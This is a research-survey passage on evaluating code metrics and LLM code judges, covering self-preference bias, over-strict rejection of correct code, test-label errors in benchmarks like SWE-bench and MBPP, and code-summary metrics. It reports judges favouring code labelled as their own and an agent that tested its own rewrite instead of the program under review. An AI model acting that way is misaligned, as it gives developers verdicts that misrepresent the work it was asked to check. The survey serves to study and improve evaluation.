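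To look for favouritism, the team subtracted the share of methods that passed the tests from the share the judge accepted. A positive result means the judge overestimated the code. For GPT-4-turbo, it was +0.41 for the model's own Java code, between +0.19 and +0.35 for code by the other models, and −0.47 for human code. All eight judges overestimated LLM code and underestimated human code. The team suggests this is because human code looks less natural to an LLM.

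This comparison exaggerates the difference. The human-written methods were the benchmark's reference solutions, and the team had kept only those that passed their tests, so no judge could overestimate them. A judge that ignores authorship might accept 72% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones. If every program is correct, its result (the share it accepts minus the share that are correct) is 0.72 − 1 = −0.28. If 30% are correct, it accepts 57% and its result is 0.57 − 0.30 = +0.27.

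Some underestimation of human-written code seems to remain after allowing for this. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods but only 28% of all correct ones, so it must have rejected a smaller share of the correct LLM-written methods. But the human solutions cover every task, while the correct LLM solutions cover only the tasks that an LLM solved, which are probably easier to judge. A fairer test would compare correct human and LLM solutions to the same tasks.

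Seven of the eight models showed no preference for their own code. GPT-4-turbo's preference was statistically significant, but the team rated the effect as negligible. Later work has found stronger effects. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports self-preference on LiveCodeBench and finds it stronger when the judge recognised an output as its own.

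A model's favouritism towards its own code is hard to separate from an inability to judge that code. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a wrong program and then, for the same reason, miss the error when judging it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that models tend to judge a task better when they can also solve it, and that earlier studies of self-preference had not separated this effect from their bias figures.

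The GPT-4-turbo study also tested whether a judge would keep its verdict when code was rewritten without changing its behaviour. The team rewrote 332 functions that both GPT models had correctly accepted, for instance by turning a for loop into a while loop or renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java methods and 36% of the Python functions. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 46% and 54%. The team doesn't report asking the models again about the unchanged functions, so some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

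### Judges that reject working code

Hardware engineers describe circuits at the register-transfer level (RTL), often in the language Verilog, and simulate them before manufacture. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 designs, each with a correct module and a buggy one, confirmed by simulation. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing LLMs. Twelve models judged the modules one at a time without running them.

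| Judge | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Typical answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 384 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 431 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 79 |

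In total, the twelve models rejected 325 correct modules and accepted 59 buggy ones. Only Llama 3.3 missed more than 3.5% of the bugs. Mahmud found that the judges misapplied Verilog rules, invented requirements about timing or coding style, and objected to valid language features. The low average grades on AXIOMBench suggest similar strictness.

A fixed false rejection rate does more damage when most programs are correct. Let c be the share of programs that are correct, f the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. The share of rejections that are mistaken is then

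$$\frac{c f}{c f + (1-c)(1-a)}$$

Suppose GPT-5.4 reviews 1,000 modules with the error rates in the table. If half are correct, it rejects 145 correct modules and 482 buggy ones, so 23% of its rejections are mistaken. If 950 are correct, it rejects 275 correct modules and only 48 buggy ones, so 85% of its rejections are mistaken, and an engineer would soon stop reading them. Claude Haiku 5.5 misses the same share of bugs but rejects far fewer correct modules, so only 26% of its rejections would be mistaken in the second case.

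A strict judge can also get credit for bugs it hasn't found. Llama 3.3 rejected 74% of the buggy modules but named the real defect in only 41% of them.

Testing a judge on artificial bugs can overstate how well it catches real ones. On 42 designs with both a real bug and a small artificial one, such as a swapped operator, the judges missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgments and the artificial one in 9 of 504. Similarly, GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java methods but rejected at least 88% of the functions with a small planted error.

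### Reasoning before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason afterwards. Reversing the order and asking the model to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step greatly reduced false rejections in three weaker judges:

| Judge | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 70% → 86% |
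| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% → 18.4% | 2.6% → 14.0% | 72% → 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% → 15.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% | 79% → 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% → 28.9% | 26.3% → 36.0% | 66% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% → 3.5% | 0.9% → 0% | 97% → 98% |

Gemma improved without missing more bugs. The two GPT models also improved, but they accepted several times as many buggy modules, which may not be worthwhile where missed bugs have serious consequences. Llama mostly became more lenient.

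Moving the reason ahead of the verdict, without the request to trace the circuit, raised accuracy by 8 points on average in the three judges that gained most. Adding the request but keeping the verdict first lowered their accuracy by 1 point, and making both changes raised it by 13 points.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, report a result that seems to contradict Mahmud's. They gave five models correct and buggy Python solutions to more than 700 tasks, and found that asking for an explanation and a fix increased misjudgements. The difference may arise because their prompts asked for the yes/no verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform it. The request for a fix may also have encouraged the models to find something to repair.

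Moon and colleagues had less success asking the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write test cases before giving its verdict. The average shift caused by their surface changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points for wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones, but accuracy on the unchanged programs also fell, from 72% to 67%.

### Blinding, repeated grading and calibration

Blinding means hiding information that shouldn't affect the verdict. Comments are easy to hide because software can delete them before the judge sees the code. The programs in the first row of Moon and colleagues' table have no comments, so that row shows the effect of deleting them. For GPT-4o, deleting comments that misdescribed the task would raise acceptance of correct Python programs from 61% back to 85%.

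Hiding who wrote the code may also reduce bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task that had no right answer and didn't involve code. Judges that didn't know who had made a selection showed no preference for their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Authorship may be harder to hide in code because a model can sometimes recognise its own style.

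Repeated grading reduces random variation but doesn't remove bias. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts per module and took the majority, which changed accuracy by between −1.3 and 0 points. All five verdicts were the same in 93% to 94% of cases. Bias can also make verdicts more consistent, so consistency is not a sign of quality. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen2.5-Coder gave the same verdict twice for 59% of program pairs without a note and for 86% with the note about tone. That note had made it choose the first answer almost every time.

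Using different models helps more, mainly because their disagreements show which verdicts to doubt. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 hardware modules and were right about 217 of those. An engineer would need to simulate only the nine on which they disagreed.

Calibration uses a set of programs with known test outcomes to measure the judge's error rates. *Bias in the Loop* recommends a small set of this kind for deciding how far to rely on a judge, but doesn't measure the benefit. One use is to correct an estimated pass rate. If a judge accepts a share s of all programs, the share that is really correct is

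$$c = \frac{s-a}{1-f-a}$$

If GPT-5.4 accepted 60% of a new set of modules, the corrected figure would be (0.60 − 0.035)/(1 − 0.289 − 0.035) = 84%. The correction doesn't show which rejections were mistaken, and it works only if the error rates are measured precisely and are the same on the new programs. With 114 correct modules, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's false rejection rate extends about nine points in either direction.

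### Newer models

Newer judges are less sensitive to the order in which they see two pieces of code. When Mahmud showed the correct and buggy modules side by side and then swapped them, Llama 3.3 changed its choice in 20 of 114 pairs and GPT-4.1 mini in 11. GPT-5.4 did so in one pair, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.4 was stable partly because it answered "neither" in 43 of 228 comparisons.

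Some new models are less strict than older ones, but not all are. The seven judges in Mahmud's study that typically wrote more than 380 tokens, including any hidden reasoning, rejected between 2% and 16% of correct modules. The five that wrote fewer than 100 rejected between 29% and 59%. GPT-5.4 is in the second group even though it is newer than o4-mini, which wrote 874 tokens and rejected 16%. Strictness therefore seems to depend more on the amount of reasoning than on the model's age.

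Self-preference has persisted, at least outside code. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

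## When the tests themselves are wrong or incomplete

The error rates and correlations in the previous sections mostly come from comparing a metric with test outcomes, and some of those outcomes are wrong. A buggy program can pass because no test triggers the bug, and a correct one can fail because a test checks for something the task description never mentioned. In both cases, a metric that rates the program correctly scores worse because its rating doesn't match the test result.

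### How a perfect judge loses points

Suppose 50 of 100 programs pass their tests, but 10 of those 50 have a bug that the tests miss. A judge that is always right accepts the 40 working programs and rejects the other 60. Measured against the test outcomes, it seems to reject 10 of 50 correct programs, a false rejection rate of 20%. Its Matthews correlation is 0.82 instead of 1.

A second judge accepts exactly the 50 programs that pass. It misses all ten hidden bugs, yet its measured correlation with the test results is 1. Wrong labels therefore favour metrics that make the same mistakes as the tests. Trained metrics are especially likely to make these mistakes because they learn from such labels.

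Let e be the share of programs labelled correct that are really buggy, f the judge's true false rejection rate, and d the share of the hidden bugs that the judge catches. Then

$$\text{measured false rejection} = (1-e)\,f + e\,d$$

The second term grows as the judge gets better at finding bugs. In the example, e is 0.2, f is 0 and d is 1, which gives the 20%. When tests instead fail correct programs, a good judge appears to accept wrong ones.

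### EvalPlus

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how many wrong programs passed HumanEval's tests. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. ChatGPT read each reference solution and proposed about 30 difficult inputs. Software then made small random changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to create about a thousand more. A generated program passes if it returns the same output as the reference on every input.

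One HumanEval task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve their order. HumanEval's tests didn't reveal the mistake, but a test with [6, 8, 1] as both lists did.

The table shows the share of tasks solved when each model writes one program per task.

| Model | Original tests | Extended tests |
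|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% |

The extended tests revealed that about 14% of the GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by as much as 19% to 29% in relative terms, depending on k. The ranking of the models also changed. ChatGPT had been level with WizardCoder and ahead of Phind on the original tests, but it was behind both on the extended ones.

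The early studies of CodeBERTScore and ICE-Score used Codex programs and HumanEval's original tests, and didn't rerun the programs on the extended tests. But 18% of the passing programs from CodeGen, a model of the same period, failed the extended tests. If 30% of a model's programs pass the original tests and 18% of those are buggy, a perfect judge would still have a correlation of 0.87 with the original results. Errors of this size can't explain why the overlap metrics and ICE-Score reached only 0.3 or 0.4.

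The EvalPlus team also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One of these, a function that checks dates, lacks a pair of brackets and so rejects the 31st of every month. HumanEval's original tests don't catch this. A metric that compares programs with this reference may penalise a program that correctly accepts 31 December.

### Patches that pass but behave differently

The tests for larger programs have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix. The developers had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix.

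Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches by three coding tools in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix. When the team ran all of a project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. The team also had an LLM write tests that pass with only one of the two patches, the model's or the developers'. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' patches.

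A patch can differ from the developers' version and still be acceptable. The team inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. In one case, a geometry library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when an option was off. The model's patch stopped the false reports by skipping the check whenever the option was off, so the library then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. Counting both problems, the team estimates that 11% of passing patches are wrong.

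Later studies found similar or larger problems. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM write plausible but wrong patches and then add tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In one task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text. This matters only if somebody has stored the password as a number, so some developers might not call it a bug.

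Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Proof* that Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. An LLM auditor then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the developers' patch. It found such inputs on 26.8% of all tasks, leaving 58.2% with a passing patch and no difference found. The patches that differed make up 32% of the passing patches, although the paper's text gives this share as 26.8%. If clear errors are as common among them as among the 77 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected, about 9% of the passing patches are clearly wrong.

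Adding tests can cause correct code to be rejected. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the developers' patch. The team revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation.

Some of the original tests are also too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. OpenAI chose the tasks for their difficulty, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, though,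 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be flawed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Errors in either benchmark carry over to any study that uses it to check a judge.

### Jin and Chen's result, retested

Label errors also affect a finding from the previous section. Jin and Chen compared a prompt that asked only for a yes/no verdict with one that also asked for an explanation and one that also asked for both an explanation and a fix. Averaged over their five models and three benchmarks, the judges rejected 41.9% of correct programs with the first prompt and 60.7% with the last. An earlier report, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), calls this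 "over-correction".

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) is a replication that used the same programs and prompts with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Farrag first checked the labels that marked programs as correct or buggy. The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a set of 40 short algorithms with known bugs. Each released MBPP test defined a function containing three assertions (checks that an output has the expected value) but never called it. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When the assertions were run, 26 of the 533 failed, as did all the programs labelled buggy.

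The 533 MBPP programs also included only 91 distinct programs, with repeats, so one wrong label could count several times. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labelled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. There were errors in the other direction too. Of the programs labelled buggy, 28 differed from an apparently correct program only in their indentation, which the prompt told the judges to ignore.

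Farrag corrected the labels in two stages, an audit and then adjudication. For the audit, Farrag ran all programs on the strongest public tests available, including those from EvalPlus, and removed any that couldn't be assessed or whose results contradicted their labels. For adjudication, Farrag searched for valid inputs on which the 424 remaining "correct" programs might fail, concentrating on those a judge had rejected, and found defects in 79 of the 424.

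The table gives the share of correct programs rejected.

| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

### Newer models or better labels?

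Both the 60.7% and the 20.3% figures use the original labels and scoring, so corrected labels don't explain the fall. The newer models probably explain most of it, but Farrag also changed the system prompt and the sampling temperature, so the effects can't be separated in this study.

Between the 20.3% and 16.0% figures, Farrag added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, read the verdicts with stricter software, and averaged the results differently. For the three Python benchmarks alone, with the stricter software used throughout, the average falls from 20.3% to 14.1% when the audited labels replace the original ones and each program counts once.

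The fall from 16.0% to 5.9% comes almost entirely from using the adjudicated labels, since the judges' answers stayed the same. The judges included a fix in 406 of their rejections of supposedly correct programs, and in 285 of those cases Farrag later found the program to be defective.

The change of models and set-up accounts for about 40 of the 55 percentage points between the first and last rows. It cut the rate by a factor of 3.0, and the later steps cut it by a further factor of 3.4, so the two reductions are similar in relative terms.

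Bad labels can't explain Jin and Chen's high figure. Suppose a fifth of the programs labelled correct were buggy, roughly the share Farrag found after the audit, and the five original models rejected all the buggy ones. By the formula above, they would still have rejected (0.607 − 0.2)/0.8 = 51% of the working programs.

Their main finding still holds with adjudicated labels, but the effect is smaller. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2) instead of 18.8. The relative increase is similar in every row of the table, where the false rejection rate is 1.4 to 1.6 times the rate for a verdict alone.

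The judges accepted only about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. Under the original scoring, the same models had seemed to accept 6% to 7%. But most of the bugs were planted, and Mahmud's hardware study found that judges miss real bugs more often than artificial ones.

Bugs may have gone unnoticed in programs that every judge accepted, which would make the adjudicated false rejection rates slightly too low. The rates also treat as defective 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, for example when a Java integer becomes too large to store. If these programs count as correct, false rejection is 5.0% when judges give only a verdict and 8.7% when they also give an explanation and fix.

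Developers may find the longer answers worth the extra false alarms. Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, asking for an explanation and fix adds two false rejections and yields about nine fixes that pass the tests. Fixes to programs that were already correct are riskier, and after adjudication, 29% of them broke the program or didn't run.

In a smaller test, a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra was allowed to run code. It rejected 18% of the HumanEval programs that were correct under the audited labels, against an average of 9% for the six judges. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, not the one it was supposed to judge. The agent used a different model from the six judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code.

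### Tests written by language models

An obvious remedy for incomplete human-written tests is to have an LLM write more. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026). They collected 2,464 programs for the HumanEval tasks and labelled them with the EvalPlus tests, which 1,560 passed and 904 failed. Each model then used the task description to judge individual programs and to write a set of tests, which the team ran on the programs.

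For the F1 score in the table, precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that are accepted. The last three columns describe the tests that each model wrote.

| Qwen2.5 model | F1 as a judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Test sets that accept the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | .76 | 33% | 94% | 35% |
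| 7B | .85 | 19% | 98% | 20% |
| 14B | .74 | 29% | 97% | 27% |
| 72B | .90 | 42% | 97% | 39% |

The F1 scores overstate how well the models judge programs. Most of the programs are correct, so accepting every one would give an F1 of 0.78, and the 3B and 14B models did no better than that. The 72B model did clearly better, but its tests rejected more than half of the correct programs.

The main cause is that most of the test sets rejected even the reference solution. In a separate study of the 14B model, 70% of the test sets ran properly but expected a wrong output, and only 9% crashed. Some tests also checked for made-up requirements, such as an error message for inputs that the description doesn't mention. Test sets that accepted the reference rejected at most about 5% of the other correct programs.

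The models were much better at choosing inputs than at predicting the correct outputs. When the team replaced each wrong expected output with the one the reference returned, the share of the 14B model's test sets that accepted the reference rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired sets still rejected 95% of wrong programs. They also rejected about 4% of the correct programs in the original collection and 7.5% of correct programs written by models from other families.

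Larger commercial models had the same problem when they answered without reasoning first. Of the correct programs, 36% passed the tests written by GPT-5.1 and 44% passed those written by Claude Opus 4.8. On a sample of 80 tasks, reasoning raised the figure for Opus from 49% to 79% but didn't help GPT-5.1. Even with reasoning, about a fifth of correct programs failed Opus's tests, though newer models may do better.

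Generated tests can safely extend human-written ones only when the expected outputs come from something other than the model that wrote them. EvalPlus calculates every expected output with a reference solution, so it depends on that solution being correct. A team without a reference should at least run the generated tests on code it knows is correct and discard any test set that the code fails. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates generated tests on several correct and incorrect patches for the same problem, which also exposes tests that accept only one way of writing the solution.

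Evaluating a metric against unchecked generated tests would badly distort the result. Suppose half of 1,000 programs are correct and the labels come from the 72B model's tests. About 211 correct programs and 17 wrong ones would pass, and the other 772 would fail. A perfect judge would accept the 289 correct programs among those 772, so its measured false acceptance rate would be 37%.

### What perfect tests would still miss

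Tests don't measure how easy a program is to read or maintain. *Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) compares functions by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. A function with a complexity of 19 and one with a complexity of 2 both count as solutions if they pass, but the first is usually harder to understand and change.

In one study, four models wrote C# programs for 85 tasks. GPT-4's programs passed 96% of their tests on average and had an average complexity of 5.2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passed 98% and had a complexity of 2.5. The pass rates were nearly equal even though GPT-4's code had about twice as many paths. But one of Claude's programs used almost 4 GB of memory on a task where the other models' programs used hardly any.

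The paper also reports a correlation of 0.075 between correctness and a combined quality score, and concludes that the two are independent. This is weak evidence because only 16 of the 340 programs failed, so correctness varied little. The quality score also includes correctness as one of its five parts.

A metric meant to measure readability should not follow test outcomes closely. The two palindrome programs from the first section differ in a single operator and are equally easy to read, so a good readability metric would give them the same score even though only one passes its tests. Its correlation with test outcomes could be close to zero, but so could that of a metric that measures nothing useful. Developers would therefore need to show that their metric agrees with programmers' ratings of readability. On AXIOMBench, where the grades cover code quality, the LLM judges failed that kind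 of check.

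## Evaluating code summaries, where no tests exist

Code summarization is the reverse of code generation. A model reads a function and writes a sentence or two about what it does, usually as the comment above the code. Researchers can't run a summary against tests, so they check their metrics against people's ratings instead.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment on whether a summary helps people understand the code. Stapleton and colleagues ran one in 2020 with 45 students and professional developers. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants understood code better with human-written summaries than with generated ones. The BLEU and ROUGE scores of the generated summaries did not correlate with how well the participants did. Few researchers have time for such experiments, so most just ask people what they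 think of a summary.

### What people rate

Raters usually grade a summary on three qualities, often from 1 to 5: content adequacy (how fully it covers what the code does), conciseness (how well it avoids unnecessary information) and fluency (how easily it reads). A line-by-line account of a function might deserve a 5 for adequacy and a 2 for conciseness, so an overall grade depends on which quality matters more to the rater.

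Two good summaries of the same function can have few words in common. "Checks whether a word is a palindrome" and "Returns True if the text reads the same in both directions" both describe the palindrome function in the first section, but they share no words. If either is the reference, the other scores 0 on BLEU and ROUGE-L. "Checks whether a word is a number" is wrong, but it shares six of its seven words with the first summary and scores 0.86 on ROUGE-L against it.

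Studies of machine translation often reduce this problem by using several references that people have checked. For code, the only reference is usually the developer's comment in the repository, which may be poor or out of date. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues had people rate developers' summaries alongside generated ones. For Java, the developers' summaries averaged 2.97 out of 5 for adequacy, and GPT-4-turbo's averaged 4.68. A metric that rewards similarity to such references can penalise a summary for improving on them.

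### From shared words to the code itself

Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) tested how large a difference in metric scores must be before people notice a difference in quality. They collected 226 surveys with 6,253 evaluations of summaries of Java methods, written by the original developers or by five models. According to Mastropaolo and colleagues, the study found that a lead of less than two points on any of the metrics did not indicate a meaningful difference in quality between two models. With larger leads, METEOR became reliable but BLEU did not. Evtikhiev and colleagues add that METEOR, chrF and BERTScore agreed best with people in comparisons of whole models.

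These ratings are less suited to judging single summaries. Crupi and colleagues found that the raters agreed little on content adequacy (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.2), so even a perfect metric would disagree with many individual ratings.

Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, tried to fix how overlap metrics treat synonyms. An overlap metric counts one wrong word whether a summary replaces the reference's "delete" with "remove", which keeps the meaning, or with "add", which reverses it. Embedding metrics such as SentenceBERT turn the summary and the reference into one vector each and measure the angle between them, so a synonym can lower the score less than an unrelated word does.

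The team paid 30 professional programmers to assess summaries of 210 Java methods, which took each programmer about three and a half hours. SentenceBERT's Spearman correlation with the ratings was about 14% higher than that of BLEU, which came near the bottom of the metrics tested. However, the main comparison used ratings of whether the generated summary was similar to the reference, not whether it was good.

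The programmers had also rated accuracy, and *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) later reported how well metrics correlated with both the similarity and accuracy ratings. For similarity, the correlations were .76 for SentenceBERT, an embedding metric, .75 for METEOR and .55 for BLEU. For accuracy, they were much lower, at .52, .47 and .33 respectively.

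SIDE, the metric that Mastropaolo and colleagues introduced, leaves out the reference and compares the summary with the code. Like MATCH, it is a trained metric based on contrastive learning. Each training example has a Java method c, a suitable summary s⁺ and an unsuitable one s⁻. A language model turns all three into vectors, and training minimises the triplet loss, whose standard form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(c, s^+) - d(c, s^-) + m\big)$$

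Here d is the distance between two vectors and m is a chosen margin. If the margin is 0.5 and the distances to the suitable and unsuitable summaries are 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is 0.2. If the unsuitable summary is instead at least 0.8 away, the loss is 0. The finished metric gives a score between −1 and 1.

On Roy's data, SIDE had the strongest correlation with people's ratings of any metric in the study, and it captured something the reference-based metrics missed. Robinson and Kummerfeld confirm a small lead over the older metrics, with a Spearman correlation of .38 against .36 for SentenceBERT and .31 for METEOR. SIDE did less well outside Java, and its correlation with adequacy ratings for Python summaries was only .10. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) describes a version retrained on 251,820 Python methods. Because the suitable summaries in the training data are developers' own comments,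 SIDE may learn some of the comments' faults.

Most researchers still evaluate code summaries by counting shared words. Robinson and Kummerfeld looked at ten papers from 2024 that proposed new summarization methods and found that six used only overlap metrics. In *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) reviewed studies that prompt an LLM to generate summaries and found that most also rely on overlap metrics.

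### Where an overlap metric beat GPT-4o

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges did worse than ROUGE-L on code summaries, even though an LLM judge can read the code and recognise a paraphrase. They took 50 inputs for each of three tasks and had three of twelve code models respond to each input, which gave 150 outputs per task. Two people graded every output from 1 to 5. The table shows Spearman correlations with the average of their grades.

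| Metric | Code translation | Code generation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | .31 | .58 | .20 |
| ROUGE-L | .29 | .56 | .48 |
| METEOR | .22 | .67 | .39 |
| chrF++ | .31 | .64 | .47 |
| BERTScore | .28 | .41 | .22 |
| GPT-4o | .71 | .55 | .25 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | .62 | .66 | .18 |
| GPT-4o, grading in batches | .74 | .60 | .23 |

Language-model judges did much better than reference-based metrics at evaluating translations from one programming language to another. The translating models often followed the original program almost line by line, while the reference was a separate solution that could behave differently in details. Similarity to the reference was therefore a poor measure of a translation's quality, but a judge could compare the translation with the original.

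On code generation, the best judge and the best overlap metric performed about equally well. Success on these tasks depended mainly on calling the right project functions, which favours overlap metrics, and the judges had little information about those functions.

The correlations for ROUGE-L and GPT-4o differ by .24, which is probably not due to chance, since each has a standard error of about .07. But the 150 summaries cover only 50 functions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

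The team also asked the judges to choose the better of two outputs or declare a tie. On summaries, GPT-4o was right in 25% of comparisons, below the 33% expected from guessing. The paper reports that the judges were very inconsistent when the two outputs swapped places, but the agreement rates it gives can't be right as described. On translation, for instance, it reports that GPT-4o with the G-Eval method gave the same verdict in both orders for only 17% of pairs. But this judge was right in 64.7% of comparisons, so it must have been right in both orders for at least 29% of pairs. The paper may have counted how often the judge chose the same position twice, which would be a sign of inconsistency.

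### Where judges did better

Crupi and colleagues had nine people rate 1,163 summaries of long Java and Python functions, with three people rating each summary. The original developers wrote some of the summaries, and five LLMs wrote the rest. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the raters, and between GPT-4-turbo and the median of the three ratings.

| Quality | Raters, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Java | Raters, Python | GPT-4-turbo, Python |
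|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | .81 | .58 | .69 | .63 |
| Conciseness | .58 | .40 | .57 | .36 |
| Fluency | .62 | .29 | .56 | .44 |

The team concluded that GPT-4-turbo was a reliable judge of summary quality, although the same model had often misjudged whether code was correct. Smaller models did much worse. GPT-3.5 reached alphas of only .18 and .17 for adequacy, and three versions of CodeLlama showed practically no agreement with people.

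These results conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they seem to. Crupi and colleagues did not calculate overlap scores, so ROUGE-L might have done well on their data too. Alpha, unlike a Spearman correlation, also falls when a judge's grades are all too low.

Robinson and Kummerfeld directly contradict Wang and colleagues. They give a language model the code, the summary and optionally the reference, and prompt it to rate the summary's accuracy on an agreement scale. Claude 3 Opus's ratings had a Spearman correlation of .47 with the overall scores in Roy's data, and GPT-4o's had .42, while ROUGE-L was the worst metric at .21. Voyage-code-3, a newer embedding model, reached .43, which is not significantly different from Claude's result.

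### What could explain the conflict

Both studies tested 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so the judge model doesn't explain why their results differ, but the summaries they judged were very different. Those in Roy's data came from models that were already old in 2021, and some contained placeholders for words outside the model's vocabulary. A judge that is given the code can easily detect such failures. Wang and colleagues used code LLMs released in 2023 and 2024, which often explained the code step by step instead of summarising it. In one example, a summary listed variable names, error handling and debug output for a method that goes through a directory and filters out some files. The raters gave it an average of 2.75, while GPT-4o gave it a 5 and praised its clarity.

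ROUGE-L automatically penalises summaries that are much longer than the reference. If the reference has 15 words and a 15-word summary matches eight of them in order, the score is 0.53. A 120-word summary that matches twelve has a higher recall but a precision of only 0.10, so it scores 0.18.

It is less clear whether LLM judges generally favour longer summaries. Robinson and Kummerfeld found mostly near-zero correlations between summary length and their judges' scores. But they studied one-line summaries, which may be too short to show the effect. On the one dataset with summaries by modern LLMs, the judges' scores rose slightly with length (correlations of .20 to .26), though the longer summaries may also have been more informative.

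What the raters saw probably also affected their grades. Wang and colleagues showed the reference to the raters but not to the judge. People who have just read a short reference are more likely to find a long explanation excessive. Crupi and colleagues included the developer's summary among those to be rated, and their raters seldom objected to length. The different writers of the Java summaries received average conciseness grades ranging from 4.45 to 4.92. GPT-3.5 and the CodeLlama models graded conciseness more strictly than the people did.

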